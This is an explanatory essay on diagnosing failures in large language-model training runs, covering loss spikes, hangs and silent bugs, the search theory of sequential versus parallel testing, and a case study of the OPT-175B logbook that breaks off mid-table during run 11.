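# Diagnosing failures in large AI training runs: sequential or parallel work?

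## What fails in a large training run, and what diagnosing it involves

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. This takes thousands of processors running for weeks or months, and these runs often go wrong. Machines break, the prediction error jumps for no obvious reason, and bugs in the code damage the model without producing an error message. Someone then has to work out what happened, often while an expensive cluster sits idle.

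It is unclear how much of that work many investigators can share. Some diagnoses may need a sequence of tests, each chosen in light of the last result, while others may need only a list of tests that a large enough team could start at the same time. The difference matters for forecasts of AI progress. If AI systems come to do AI research, a developer could put thousands of copies of a good researcher on a problem, but the copies would help only with the parts of the work that can be divided. A diagnosis that needs ten one-day tests in strict order takes ten days however many investigators work on it, unless they find a shorter list of tests or a faster way to run each one.

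### How a run moves forward

At each step of a training run, the processors read a batch of text. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, a batch was 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens (word fragments), or about 34 million tokens. The model predicts each next token in the batch, and the loss measures how wrong the predictions were on average. The software then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. An optimizer turns the gradient into an update, and the learning rate scales how far the parameters move. Because gradients are occasionally enormous, teams usually track the gradient norm, meaning the gradient's overall size, and clip (shrink) any gradient whose norm exceeds a cap. In *K2-Horizon*, the cap was 1.0, and clipping affected 1.5% of the largest model's steps in the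 first phase of its training and 0.5% in the second.

Leaving refinements aside, a step is

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η · uₙ

where θₙ stands for all the parameters after step n, η for the learning rate, and uₙ for the update that the optimizer works out from the gradient at θₙ. The software cannot compute the next gradient until it has θₙ₊₁. So nobody can work out step 100,000 without step 99,999, however many processors they own, and the largest *K2-Horizon* model went through 450,000 steps this way.

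Adding processors makes each step bigger or faster. In data parallelism, groups of processors each take a share of the batch and combine their gradients before updating any parameters. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of a single model layer across several processors, which must exchange results within every layer. In both arrangements, all the processors have to wait for the slowest one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model trained on about 16,000 GPUs, notes that one failed GPU may force a restart of the whole job and that one slow GPU can hold back thousands of others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a less tightly synchronized design, in which several groups train on their own shares of the data and exchange pieces of the model in the background. Within each group, the steps still run one after another.

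Checkpoints, saved copies of the model and optimizer from which training can resume, break the chain into manageable lengths. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) lists their contents: the parameters, the optimizer's state (about twice the size of the parameters), the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step count, the state of the random number generator and the place in the data. For a model with 20 billion parameters, a checkpoint took up 232 gigabytes, and a plain save halted training for 23.6 seconds. The *K2-Horizon* team saved about every 250 steps.

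Accounts of troubled runs often describe two uses of checkpoints. In a rollback, the team stops the run and resumes from an earlier checkpoint, often with a changed setting. In a replay, it repeats a stretch of training to see whether the failure recurs. Much of the scope for parallel investigation comes from starting several replays from one checkpoint at once. But each full-scale replay occupies a full-scale cluster and must still run its training steps in order.

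### Four kinds of failure

Engineers follow a run mainly through its log and two curves, the loss and the gradient norm.

In a crash or a hang, the curves stop. A crash leaves an error message, though it may point to the wrong place. In a hang, every processor is waiting for a data exchange that never completes, so there is no message. Foreman describes a job that logged step 37 and then produced no output; a watchdog program killed it after 30 minutes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that failures with clear messages took about a minute to notice and 2 to 15 minutes to locate, while one communication hang required more than an hour and a half of manual work.

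A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, which may or may not recover. Most spikes are tiny. Half of those that *K2-Horizon* counts in the first phase of its largest run lasted four steps or fewer, and in one mild case the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. In a severe case, it rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The gradient norm gave warning of a spike only in the last ten steps before it, and by then the spike may already have begun.

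Divergence is a rise in the loss from which the run does not recover on its own. It can begin as a spike that partly recovers, but *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) also shows runs whose loss turned upward without a spike. Divergence can start within a few steps or late in a run. When Foreman and colleagues tested learning rates for an 80-billion-parameter model, the gradient norm went to infinity within the first dozen or so steps, one step before the loss showed any sign of trouble. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models whose losses were nearly identical for most of the run, until the loss of the one with the higher learning rate began to rise and did not recover.

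A silent bug is a mistake in code, data or settings that makes the model worse without stopping the run or raising an error. The training curves can look healthy throughout. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system for checking training software, which found 61 problems across three software frameworks and five models. Of these problems, 32 were silent. In one case, a framework loaded an open model with 32 of its weight matrices transposed. The matrices were square, so shape checks didn't catch the mistake. Training started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 when the model was loaded correctly, but the loss then fell and the run passed the tests for stable training. Another bug left the token that ends a reply out of the training target, so the model wasn't trained on when to stop.

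### One symptom, many causes

None of these symptoms is enough to identify the cause. Wan and colleagues traced 26 hangs in a month of ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs each, 21 to infrastructure and 5 to the users' own code. Infrastructure also caused 21 of 62 illegal memory accesses, an error that most programmers would take for a bug. Silent errors have similarly varied causes. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 with known causes and found 32% in user code, 32% in the training framework, 12% in mathematical operations, 12% in hardware, 8% in the compiler and 4% elsewhere.

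Loss spikes are probably the worst case to diagnose. Bekman and Foreman usually blame a bad pocket of data, but they add that the batch just before a spike tends to look ordinary, and that a batch can be as long as a book. A batch of 34 million tokens is closer to a few hundred books. Spikes can also come from too high a learning rate or from faulty hardware. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) studied silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. They flipped bits during matrix multiplications on one GPU. Some flips had no visible effect on the loss. Others caused short spikes in the loss or the gradient norm, and some of the small loss spikes were impossible to tell from normal training.

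To save time and memory, training does much of its arithmetic in 16 bits. The older 16-bit format, fp16, can't hold values larger than 65,504, and any magnitude below 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) becomes zero. A gradient of 2⁻²⁷, for example, becomes zero in fp16, so its parameter gets no update. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss by a constant, such as 8, before computing gradients. Every gradient then grows eightfold, and this one becomes 2⁻²⁴, the smallest positive value fp16 can hold. Before the update, the software divides the gradients by 8 at higher precision. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and reported that an object-detection model that diverged in fp16 without scaling trained successfully with a factor of 8.

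Too large a factor causes overflow instead. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 65,536 as a common default. With that factor, a gradient of exactly 1 becomes 65,536, which is over the fp16 limit and is stored as infinity. A single infinity can ruin the parameters if the update goes ahead. In the textbook's example, the same factor still left 35.9% of one layer's gradients at zero, so one factor can be too big for some gradients and too small for others. Current software adjusts the factor during the run. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes a procedure that lowers the factor as soon as an overflow occurs and raises it after a number of steps without one. A factor that keeps dropping is therefore a symptom of repeated overflow.

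The newer format, bf16, covers a much wider range of magnitudes with less precision, so it needs no loss scaling but loses small differences. Wen and colleagues found a setup that kept the parameters themselves in bf16. In that setup, 92% of the sampled parameters that a step should have changed did not move, while the loss looked normal. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, small models diverged with a bf16 output layer but not with a 32-bit one. All their runs used QK norm, which normalizes the query and key vectors in attention (the part of the model that relates tokens to each other). This keeps attention scores from growing without limit, so that other known source of spikes did not affect the comparison.

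### The diagnostic cycle

A diagnosis starts from a symptom with many possible causes. Investigators list causes, choose a test, wait, read the result, revise the list and repeat. A round is a set of tests that the team starts together and whose results it reads before choosing the next set. The test wait is the time from starting a test to having a readable result. How long a diagnosis takes depends on the number of rounds and the test waits, and extra investigators can do more to reduce the number of rounds than to shorten the waits.

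Wen and colleagues describe an unusually clear example of a diagnosis by an AI coding agent under human review. A job on eight servers ran out of memory at its first step. The job's records showed that certain processors had each tried to allocate hundreds of gigabytes at once, which suggested an operation whose memory use grew faster than the length of the text. To test this, the agent ran one training step on a single server with long texts and reproduced the error in about three minutes. The error also recurred when the agent varied how the work was split across processors, which ruled out communication between servers as the cause. The agent then found the operation by reading the code, and a small calculation on an ordinary processor reproduced the sizes of all 16 logged memory requests exactly. The choice of the first test depended on the records, but the variations on it were independent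 of one another and could have run in parallel.

Most diagnoses are slower. Wen and colleagues cite a study of another production platform, where engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a training failure escalated to them, and 41.9% of these cases took more than a day. Jiang and colleagues describe developers repeatedly changing a setting and rerunning the job while the real cause lies elsewhere.

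Waits are long partly because some failures take a long time to appear. To test a fix for a divergence that comes late in training, the team has to train that far, or start from a late checkpoint and hope that the cause had not already taken effect by then. The usual way to shorten the wait is a proxy run, a smaller or shorter run that reproduces or tests something about the large one. Proxies let a team try many things at once on a fraction of the hardware, but they work only if the failure also appears at the smaller size, and it does not always. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes an instability that smaller models had not shown. Two changes to how the model routes tokens among its specialized sub-networks failed to remove it. One other change worked but lowered benchmark scores, another slowed training by about 5%, and the developers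 settled on a penalty for large outputs from the sub-networks.

Replays can separate hardware faults from software faults, because a code error tends to recur at the same step and an error from a flaky processor does not. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs from one checkpoint on one ByteDance cluster. The first two spiked, the next two were clean, and later runs spiked at different steps, which pointed to a defective GPU. No run depended on an earlier one, so in principle all ten could have run at once on separate clusters. Only one cluster had the bad GPU, so the replays on the other nine would presumably have come back clean, which would also have been informative, and quicker. But someone has to think of trying other clusters, and Zheng and colleagues say that engineers suspect software by default, often spending days or weeks on it and turning to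 hardware only after ruling out other explanations.

### Diagnosis and mitigation

Many investigations stop before they find a cause. A mitigation is a change that lets the run continue without establishing why it failed, and it is often the sensible choice when an idle cluster costs money. Wan and colleagues designed their system to remove a whole group of suspect machines and restart the job, rather than delay it to find the faulty one.

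Teams mostly work around loss spikes without finding the cause. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) recounts that Google's PaLM team saw dozens of spikes, never found the root cause, and got past them by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping some batches. The *K2-Horizon* run resumed more than forty times from one checkpoint before rolling back further worked. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two techniques that kept its training stable, one that computes routing decisions in advance and one that caps certain internal values. It justifies the cap by saying that it worked in practice.

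A successful mitigation is weak evidence about the cause. If a run survives after the team skips some data, the data may have been bad, or skipping it may have changed the parameters' path just enough to avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues tested this in small models and found that skipping the batches that set off a spike only postponed the next one. The 2026 review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* still lists the mechanism behind spikes in large runs as an open problem.

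### What the logbooks can and cannot show

Judging whether a diagnosis had to be sequential requires knowing, in each case, what the team suspected, what it tested, which tests depended on an earlier result, how long each took, and whether the team found the cause or only worked around it. The best sources are the logbooks that some teams kept during training and later published. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists them, including those for GLM-130B, IDEFICS-80B, Meta's OPT-175B, and BigScience's early experiments and BLOOM-176B model.

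Logbooks record what a team did, not what a team ten times larger could have done. A team with one cluster tries one thing at a time even when its ideas are unrelated, so the order of the entries is weak evidence that the tests had to be run in that order. The reader has to judge whether the second test would have made sense before anyone knew the result of the first, often from only a line or two of notes. If the entry ends in a mitigation, the reader cannot tell how long a real diagnosis would have taken.

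The sample is also skewed. The listed logbooks date from 2021 to 2023, and the BLOOM, GLM and OPT runs used roughly 400 to 1,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a run on 16,000 GPUs, with few loss spikes and no divergence that needed intervention. The logbooks also omit silent bugs that nobody noticed.

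## The theory of searching for a cause: when tests can run side by side

Knowing the fewest rounds in which a search could have finished helps us judge whether the tests in a logbook had to run in the order they did. Search theory gives that number under strong assumptions. Most of the results assume a known list of possible causes and tests that never give a wrong answer, and a real training failure often meets neither condition.

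### Where the days go

A simple model of the time a diagnosis takes is

T = D + R(h + w)

where D is the time until someone notices the failure, R is the number of rounds, h is the thinking time in each round and w is the test wait. Suppose nobody notices for 5 days, and the search then takes 10 rounds, each with half a day of thinking and two days of waiting. The total is 5 + 10 × 2.5 = 30 days.

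More investigators mainly reduce R, since they can prepare and run more tests in each round. If R falls from 10 to 3, the total falls to 12.5 days. Faster thinkers reduce h, which helps less. Even with h at zero, the diagnosis takes 25 days, because 20 days of waiting remain. Reproducing the failure faster reduces w. If someone finds a proxy run that shows the failure in 0.1 days (about two and a half hours), the total falls to 11 days, even with ten rounds.

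How much each improvement helps depends on the others. Once w is down to 0.1 days, thinking takes up 5 of the 6 days after detection, and instant thinking would cut the total from 11 days to 6. So an AI system that reasons a hundred times faster than a person would greatly help a team with a good proxy but make little difference to one waiting on two-day replays. Neither team can reduce its total time below D without better monitoring.

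The terms aren't fully separate, although the model treats them that way. A round of thirty tests takes longer to design and interpret than a round of one. A good thinker may also guess better and so need fewer rounds. The value of w stays at two days only if every test in the round has its own hardware.

### Searching an ordered history

Suppose a training setup worked last month and fails today, and exactly one of the 1,000 code changes in between caused the failure. Engineers can rebuild the software as it stood after any change and test it. If the test fails, the cause is that change or an earlier one, and otherwise it is a later one. With one test at a time, the best plan is to test the middle of the remaining range, which halves the range each time. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

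If the engineers run p tests per round, they can space them evenly to divide the range into p + 1 segments. The results show which segment contains the cause, and the next round divides that segment again. The search takes log₍ₚ₊₁₎ 1,000 rounds, rounded up. The last column below gives the time model's result for that many rounds, again assuming 5 days to notice the failure and 2.5 days per round.

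| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 12.5 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 10 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 7.5 |

Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*, showed that no other plan beats this one in the worst case. However the engineers place p tests, at least one of the p + 1 segments contains at least 1/(p + 1) of the suspects, and the culprit may be in that segment. The speed-up from p testers is therefore only log₂(p + 1). Thirty-one testers make the search five times as fast, and 999 make it ten times as fast. Most of the gain comes from the first few testers. Running nine tests at a time already saves 17.5 of the 30 days.

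The nine-way plan assumes enough hardware to run nine tests at once. A team with a single cluster would have to run the plan's 27 tests one after another, which would take 54 days. Halving would take 20 days, so it is the right method for that team.

Snir's speed-up also depends on every processor receiving each result immediately. If only one processor at a time can read a given piece of shared memory, coordination cancels nearly all of the gain. This matters for computers whose tests take nanoseconds, but investigators who have waited two days for a replay can tell each other the outcome in a few minutes.

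Google uses this kind of search on its own code. It doesn't have the resources to run every test on every change, so when a test fails, it has to search for the change that broke it. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that can start several test runs in a round. The runs divide the changes into segments that are about equally likely to contain the culprit, rather than segments of equal length. Changes start with a higher probability if they touch files that the failing test depends on most directly. Such prior information can save as many rounds as a lot of extra hardware. At Google, it made the search more efficient, and the system found many more culprits with just two test runs.

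### Testing suspects in groups

Tests on an ordered history give a great deal of overlapping information. In date order, all the clean versions come before all the failing ones, so p tests can come out in only p + 1 ways. If the engineers could instead apply any subset of the changes, p tests could come out in up to 2ᵖ ways, and a single round would need far fewer tests.

Whether the tests in a search can run side by side is a question in group testing. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace the field to the 1940s, when Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples from many US Army recruits and testing each pool for syphilis. A negative result would clear everyone in the pool. In adaptive testing, each pool may depend on earlier results. In nonadaptive testing, the investigators fix all the pools in advance, so the tests can run at the same time.

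If exactly one of 64 changes to a training setup causes a failure, six tests can identify it, assuming that the tests never err and that any combination of changes will run. The changes are numbered from 0 to 63, and each number is written with six binary digits. The first test applies every change whose first digit is 1 to the old, working setup. The second applies every change whose second digit is 1, and so on up to the sixth. If change 37, which is 100101 in binary, causes the failure, then tests 1, 4 and 6 fail and the other three pass. Writing 1 for each failed test and 0 for each passed test, in order, gives the number of the faulty change in binary.

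Halving the list step by step also takes six tests, but in six rounds. In the time model above, that takes 20 days, compared with 7.5 when the tests run side by side. Neither method can work with five tests, because five yes-or-no results have only 32 possible patterns and there are 64 suspects. Aldridge and colleagues call this the counting bound. It applies to both adaptive and nonadaptive testing, so working in sequence saves no tests here.

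In one round, the same method would find one culprit among 1,000 changes with ten tests, where the ordered search needed 999. This reduction depends on whether engineers can separate the changes. Often they can't, because change 40 may edit a function that change 39 introduced. The settings of a run, such as the learning rate, the number format and the order of the data, are probably easier to mix than a month of code changes.

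### Several faults, interacting faults and noise

The six-test scheme can identify the wrong change when two changes are faulty. Suppose changes 37 and 26 are both faulty and either one is enough to cause the failure. In binary they are 100101 and 011010, so every digit is 1 in one of them, and all six tests fail. Change 63 would produce the same pattern if it were the only fault, so the scheme would wrongly identify it as the cause. There are 2,016 possible pairs among 64 suspects, so by the counting bound any scheme for finding two faults needs at least 11 tests.

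Fixing the plan in advance requires many more tests as the number of faults grows, at least for a team that insists on certainty. According to Aldridge and colleagues, adaptive testing can find k faults among n suspects with about k log₂(n/k) tests. The usual nonadaptive design that guarantees the right answer needs at least ½(k + 1)(k + 2) tests, which grows roughly with the square of k, unless testing each suspect separately would take fewer.

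A few extra rounds recover most of the loss. For long lists, a team that accepts a small chance of error can get close to the counting bound in two rounds, and four rounds are enough to do so with certainty. Medical laboratories made a similar compromise during the Covid-19 pandemic because PCR tests are slow. Aldridge and colleagues report that the most widely used pooling method was Dorfman's, which tests the pools in one round and everyone in the positive pools in a second.

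Usually nobody knows how many faults there are. Bshouty (2026), in *A Tight Scale-Locality Bound for Partial Detection in Non-Adaptive Group Testing*, proved that fixed plans then require many tests, even when the aim is to find just one fault. A pool is informative only if it contains about one fault on average, because much smaller pools nearly always pass and much larger ones nearly always fail. Without knowing the number of faults, the team has to prepare pools of every size, and the number of tests grows as the square of log n, where n is the number of suspects. For 1,000 suspects, that means on the order of 100 tests, ignoring constant factors, while halving finds one fault in about 11. Here too, a second round would help a lot, because the team could first estimate the number of faults and then choose pools of the right size.

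Faults that appear only when changes are combined are worse, because they break the assumption that a clean test clears every change in it. Suppose the run fails only when changes 37 and 26 are both present. No pool in the six-test scheme contains both, so every test is clean, and the results point to change 0. Halving can fail in the same way if the two changes end up in different halves. But an investigator who tests both halves and finds both clean knows immediately that something is wrong with the assumption, and can redesign the next test. A team that had committed to a large fixed plan would find out only after running all of it.

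Noise also causes errors, though its effect on the number of rounds is smaller. Henderson and colleagues evaluated their system on 13,600 test failures at Google, and about 40% of these had no culprit because the test had failed at random. If a test fails at random 20% of the time, it takes about six extra runs to reduce the chance of mistaking a random failure for a real one to 1 in 10,000. When there was a culprit, ordinary halving without repeats found it about 96.1% of the time, compared with 97.5% for Google's algorithm. Ordinary halving did much worse when there was no culprit.

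When a training failure is intermittent, a failed replay is often reliable evidence and a clean one doubtful, the reverse of how Google treats failures and passes. A clean replay may be luck, as it was for two of the first four replays on the ByteDance cluster with the defective GPU. If a fault shows up in half of all replays, seven clean replays in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Those seven don't depend on each other, so a team with enough hardware can run them at the same time. But if the fault is in a single machine, the replays have to run one after another.

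### Suspects nobody has listed, and tests nobody can design yet

Every calculation so far assumed that someone had already listed the possible causes. In the six-test scheme, a cause missing from the list produces a misleading answer instead of a warning. For example, if bad data in every test causes the failure, all six tests fail and the results point to change 63. A careful team would leave the numbers 0 and 63 unassigned, so that six clean tests or six failed tests would mean the list is probably wrong. This catches some unlisted causes but doesn't identify them.

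*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) is the classic account of this kind of reasoning. Platt, a biophysicist, thought some sciences moved faster than others because their researchers worked by exclusion. They wrote down several hypotheses, ran an experiment designed so that each possible outcome would rule out at least one, and repeated the procedure on whatever remained. Platt compares this to climbing a tree, where the result of each experiment determines which branch to take. In an example from chemistry textbooks, a student adds a reagent to an unknown sample. If a red precipitate forms, the student filters the sample and adds a second reagent. If not, the student adds a different one.

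Platt calls this the minimum sequence of steps. That seems too strong, since Platt's own recipe allows several experiments at one fork, and the arithmetic of multiway search then applies. Platt also says that hypotheses and experiments have to be invented, and that there is no fixed procedure for doing so. Extra people can help with this without any extra hardware. Platt describes blackboards at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge with the newest result at the top, two or three explanations below it, and suggested experiments under those. Colleagues came by during the day and argued about which experiments wouldn't work. The physicist Leo Szilard similarly suggested at a 1958 conference that a little thought might show there were only about five ways for cells to build proteins, and that a few experiments could then decide between them.

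Searching a tree of this kind all at once can take many tests. In a diagnosis with five steps and four branches at each, the first step might be to find out whether the fault is in the data, the code, the settings or the hardware. If it is in the code, the second step is to find out which of four components is at fault, and the remaining steps narrow it further. A team that tests all four branches at each step runs 20 tests in five rounds, which takes 17.5 days in the time model. To finish in one round, it would have to cover all 4⁵ = 1,024 endpoints. Pooling could cut that to ten tests if one test could cover any set of endpoints, but this won't work when the endpoints need different kinds of test, such as a memory check for one and a new data order for another.

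As a compromise, the team could take two steps at a time, testing all 16 combinations in the first round, 16 more in the second and the last four in the third. This would take 36 tests and 12.5 days. The 16 additional tests would save five days.

But even this requires the team to know the second set of branches before it has the first result. Sometimes it does, because it already knows the software's components. In other cases the first result is a surprising number in a log, and nobody would have thought of the next test without seeing it. Then the second round has to wait for the first, however much hardware the team has. This distinction is probably the most important one for judging real cases. It is also the hardest to apply from a logbook, because a test often looks obvious once someone has thought of it.

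### When testing everything at once is worth the money

A team that can run its tests side by side may still prefer to run them one at a time, because finding the cause early makes the remaining tests unnecessary. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) models this trade-off for product designers. In the model, one of N candidates is right, and each test checks a single candidate. A test costs c, and each round of waiting costs c_τ, however many tests it includes. The designer should test the most likely candidates first. How many to test at once depends on the ratio of c to c_τ. Expensive tests favour working in sequence, while slow tests or costly delays favour working in parallel.

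The extremes are easy to state. Testing everything at once is best when the delay of one round costs at least as much as testing all N candidates. When the candidates are equally likely, testing one at a time is best only if a single test costs more than (N + 1)/2 rounds of delay. In between, the designer should test in batches. The number of batches is

n = ½ + √(¼ + 2cN/c_τ)

rounded down, with the last batch empty. Batch i should hold a share 2(n − i)/(n(n − 1)) of the total probability, so the batches shrink as the search goes on.

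The model fits a stalled training run fairly well. Suppose there are ten equally likely causes, the main cluster sits idle during the search, and each test is a full-scale replay on a rented cluster of the same size. A test then costs as much as a round of delay, and the formula gives n = 5, which means batches of 4, 3, 2 and 1. On average, the search takes 6.5 tests and two rounds, which together cost as much as 8.5 tests. Running the tests all at once or one at a time would cost as much as 11.

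Now suppose a proxy run needs only 1% of the hardware but takes as long as a full-scale test. Testing all ten causes at once then costs the equivalent of 1.1 full-scale tests, against about 5.6 for testing them one by one, so parallel work is the obvious choice. Loch and colleagues describe the same shift in drug development. As screening became cheaper, companies went from testing perhaps 5 to 10 compounds per batch to testing hundreds or thousands.

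A proxy that is faster and uses less compute could favor either parallel or sequential testing. If each result arrives within minutes, waiting for it adds little delay, and the team may as well look at one result before choosing the next test. So a team that runs fast tests in sequence isn't necessarily missing an opportunity.

The theory is less settled on how imperfect tests affect the choice between parallel and sequential work. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* says in its published abstract that they make parallel strategies less attractive, but a 1999 draft concluded the opposite. The draft's model also ruled out testing one candidate several times in the same round, which a team with spare hardware would naturally do if a replay were unreliable. Neither version is a safe basis for decisions about intermittent failures.

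Loch and colleagues also show how quickly the number of tests grows when parts of a design interact. They use the economist Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials and 100 settings on each. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, a thief needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all, and ten thieves could take a dial each. Without the clicks, the thief has to search 100¹⁰ combinations, and no realistic number of helpers is enough. A training failure that depends on one particular combination of settings can be like the safe without clicks, unless some measurement inside the run, such as the gradient norm of a single layer, shows when an individual setting is right.

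### Adding people

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (2002) tries to explain how thousands of loosely organized volunteers built Linux, a reliable operating system. He claims in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often* that "Debugging is parallelizable". Debuggers have to report to a coordinating developer, he argues, but they hardly need to talk to one another. Each uses the program differently and has different tools and habits, so a bug that baffles most of them may be obvious to someone. Frequent releases keep them from wasting time on bugs that others have already fixed.

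Fred Brooks took the opposing view in *The Mythical Man-Month*, writing that adding people to a late software project makes it later because newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. Raymond summarizes the argument in *Beyond Brooks's Law* by saying that the work done by N programmers grows as N, while complexity, the risk of bugs and the number of communication paths grow as N². Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950. If a hundred debuggers each report only to one coordinator, there are 100 paths.

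The two claims are compatible because they cover different work. Brooks was writing about building parts that have to fit together, and Raymond about finding faults in something that already exists. Raymond even quotes Brooks's remark that more users find more bugs. He also concedes that more testers may not make the "deepest" bug any simpler for the developer, but says they raise the chance that it will look simple to one of them.

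Every Linux volunteer could run the whole program at home. With thousands of machines testing it in thousands of ways, w was short and tests cost almost nothing. People investigating a training failure can also divide up the code, the logs and the small proxy runs, but they can't each have a 16,000-GPU cluster. Raymond's evidence also concerns how many bugs a crowd finds over months, rather than how long it takes to find a particular one. A crowd can clear a long list of bugs quickly even if each hard one still takes someone ten rounds.

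Brooks's warning applies more to repairs, where several people may have to change the same training code, and to a crisis in which newcomers must learn the system before they can suggest anything useful. Forecasting models that apply a penalty to parallel labor tend to combine this coordination overhead with the waiting between rounds, although better communication would reduce only the overhead.

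## The OPT-175B logbook

OPT-175B is a language model with 175 billion parameters that Meta trained in late 2021 and released in May 2022. Meta wanted to give researchers a model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3, which is the same size, and to show what training it had involved. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the main problems in about a page. The 114-page logbook is much messier. It contains the on-call engineers' notes on what broke and what they tried.

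Susan Zhang, one of the paper's lead authors, later described the runs in several talks. Most of the run-by-run detail comes from notes that listeners took at two of these talks, a workshop in December 2022 and a Stanford seminar on March 1, 2023. The notes are terse and sometimes conflict, so the exact settings are less certain than the paper's figures.

### One cluster for three months

Five engineers started work on OPT-175B in about September 2021, with roughly 1,000 A100 GPUs in Microsoft's cloud for three months. They planned to train on 300 billion tokens, which would take about 33 days on 992 GPUs if nothing failed. That left about two months for choosing settings, fixing code and recovering from breakdowns. Their only help with maintaining the machines came from the cloud provider's support staff.

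At about 2.1 million tokens per batch, training on 300 billion tokens takes 143,000 steps, at 20 seconds per step. So a failure that appears within 300 steps takes at most 100 minutes to reproduce from scratch, while one that appears at step 50,000 takes more than eleven days unless there is a checkpoint from shortly before it.

The engineers were also under pressure to keep the cluster busy. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes built around OPT-175B, quotes a logbook warning that idle nodes cost $2,500 an hour. If that means the whole cluster, leaving it idle for a day while the team thought through a problem cost $60,000. This probably helps explain why the team tended to try the next plausible fix immediately.

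The engineers first tested their code and data on smaller models, which took less compute. These "kitchen-sink" runs, as they called them, exposed serious problems with the dataset. One was probably a processing mistake that had put extra escape characters into the text. The model was lowering its loss by learning to predict these characters, which made the loss curve misleadingly good. Zhang and colleagues also dropped some parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, partly because they made the gradient norm spike in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

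Those data tests would have been easy to run in parallel. Each part of the Pile could have had its own run, and no run would have depended on another's result. A 1.3-billion-parameter model needs about 1/135 of the full model's computation per token, so about eight GPUs could have processed text roughly as fast as the whole cluster did with the full model.

### Runs 1 to 10

The full-size settings were harder to choose. Meta's own language group had been using different values from those OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA had published. Nobody on the team knew which would work better at this size, so they spent October finding out.

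Run 1 used the lab's settings and learned poorly. For run 2, the engineers raised weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, from 0.01 to 0.1. The loss stopped improving. For run 3, they moved more settings toward those of GPT-3 and Megatron, NVIDIA's training code. They capped the gradient norm at 1.0 and changed two constants in Adam, the optimizer. Around this time they found a bug in their own tensor-parallel code.

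In run 4 they went back to an older version of that code and returned weight decay to 0.01. In run 5 they set it to 0.1 again, changed the clipping and lengthened the warmup, the period when the learning rate climbs from zero. By run 6 they had fixed the bug, so they repeated run 4's settings with the clipping cap at 1.0. They still weren't satisfied, so in run 7 they returned weight decay to 0.1, used a longer warmup and dropped the incomplete final batch. They made more adjustments for stability in runs 8 and 9. In run 10 they doubled the batch to 4 million tokens and saw no difference. They then returned to 2 million because they thought, with some doubt, that more and smaller steps would be gentler.

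(The minutes of the December 2022 workshop by Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, mention a decrease in weight decay among the early experiments. This may be the change in run 4, since returning to 0.01 makes sense only if someone had raised it.)

The engineers changed weight decay five times in seven runs, but never alone on code they knew to be correct. The ten runs therefore provide very little evidence about weight decay, or about any other setting except perhaps batch size.

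Almost none of these tests depended on the result of an earlier one. Weight decay, clipping, warmup, Adam's constants and batch size are five separate choices. If each has two options and they don't interact much, eight well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate the effect of every choice. Eight clusters could have run all eight at once. Even a single cluster could have run them in less time than the ten actual runs took, assuming runs of similar length, and the results would have been easier to interpret.

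But the bug would have spoiled all eight. The comparisons depended on the tensor-parallel code being correct, so more clusters in early October would only have produced more worthless comparisons at the same time. Checking the code doesn't take a cluster, though. An engineer can run one small layer on a single GPU, run it again split across several, and compare the outputs and gradients. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* recommends automated tests of this general kind, which take seconds, and cites OPT's wasted runs as the reason for having them. Another engineer with eight GPUs might have saved a good part of the month by spending an afternoon on such a check.

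### Run 11

In early November the team settled on its best guesses for the settings and began its first serious attempt at the full run. The peak learning rate was 30 × 10⁻⁵, five times GPT-3's 6 × 10⁻⁵. The model also had extra normalization layers from a recent design called NormFormer. Training became unstable within a few hundred steps, and ten restarts followed.

| Restart | What changed | What the test depended on |
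|---|---|---|
| 11.1 | Learning rate cut to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | The first instability |
| 11.2 | Gradient cap cut from 2.5 to 1.5 | The first instability |
| 11.3 | Nothing; relaunch after a memory fault | Not a test |
| 11.4 | Less frequent validation, to save time | Not a test |
| 11.5 | Cap cut to 1.0 | Gradient norm still spiking at 1.5 |
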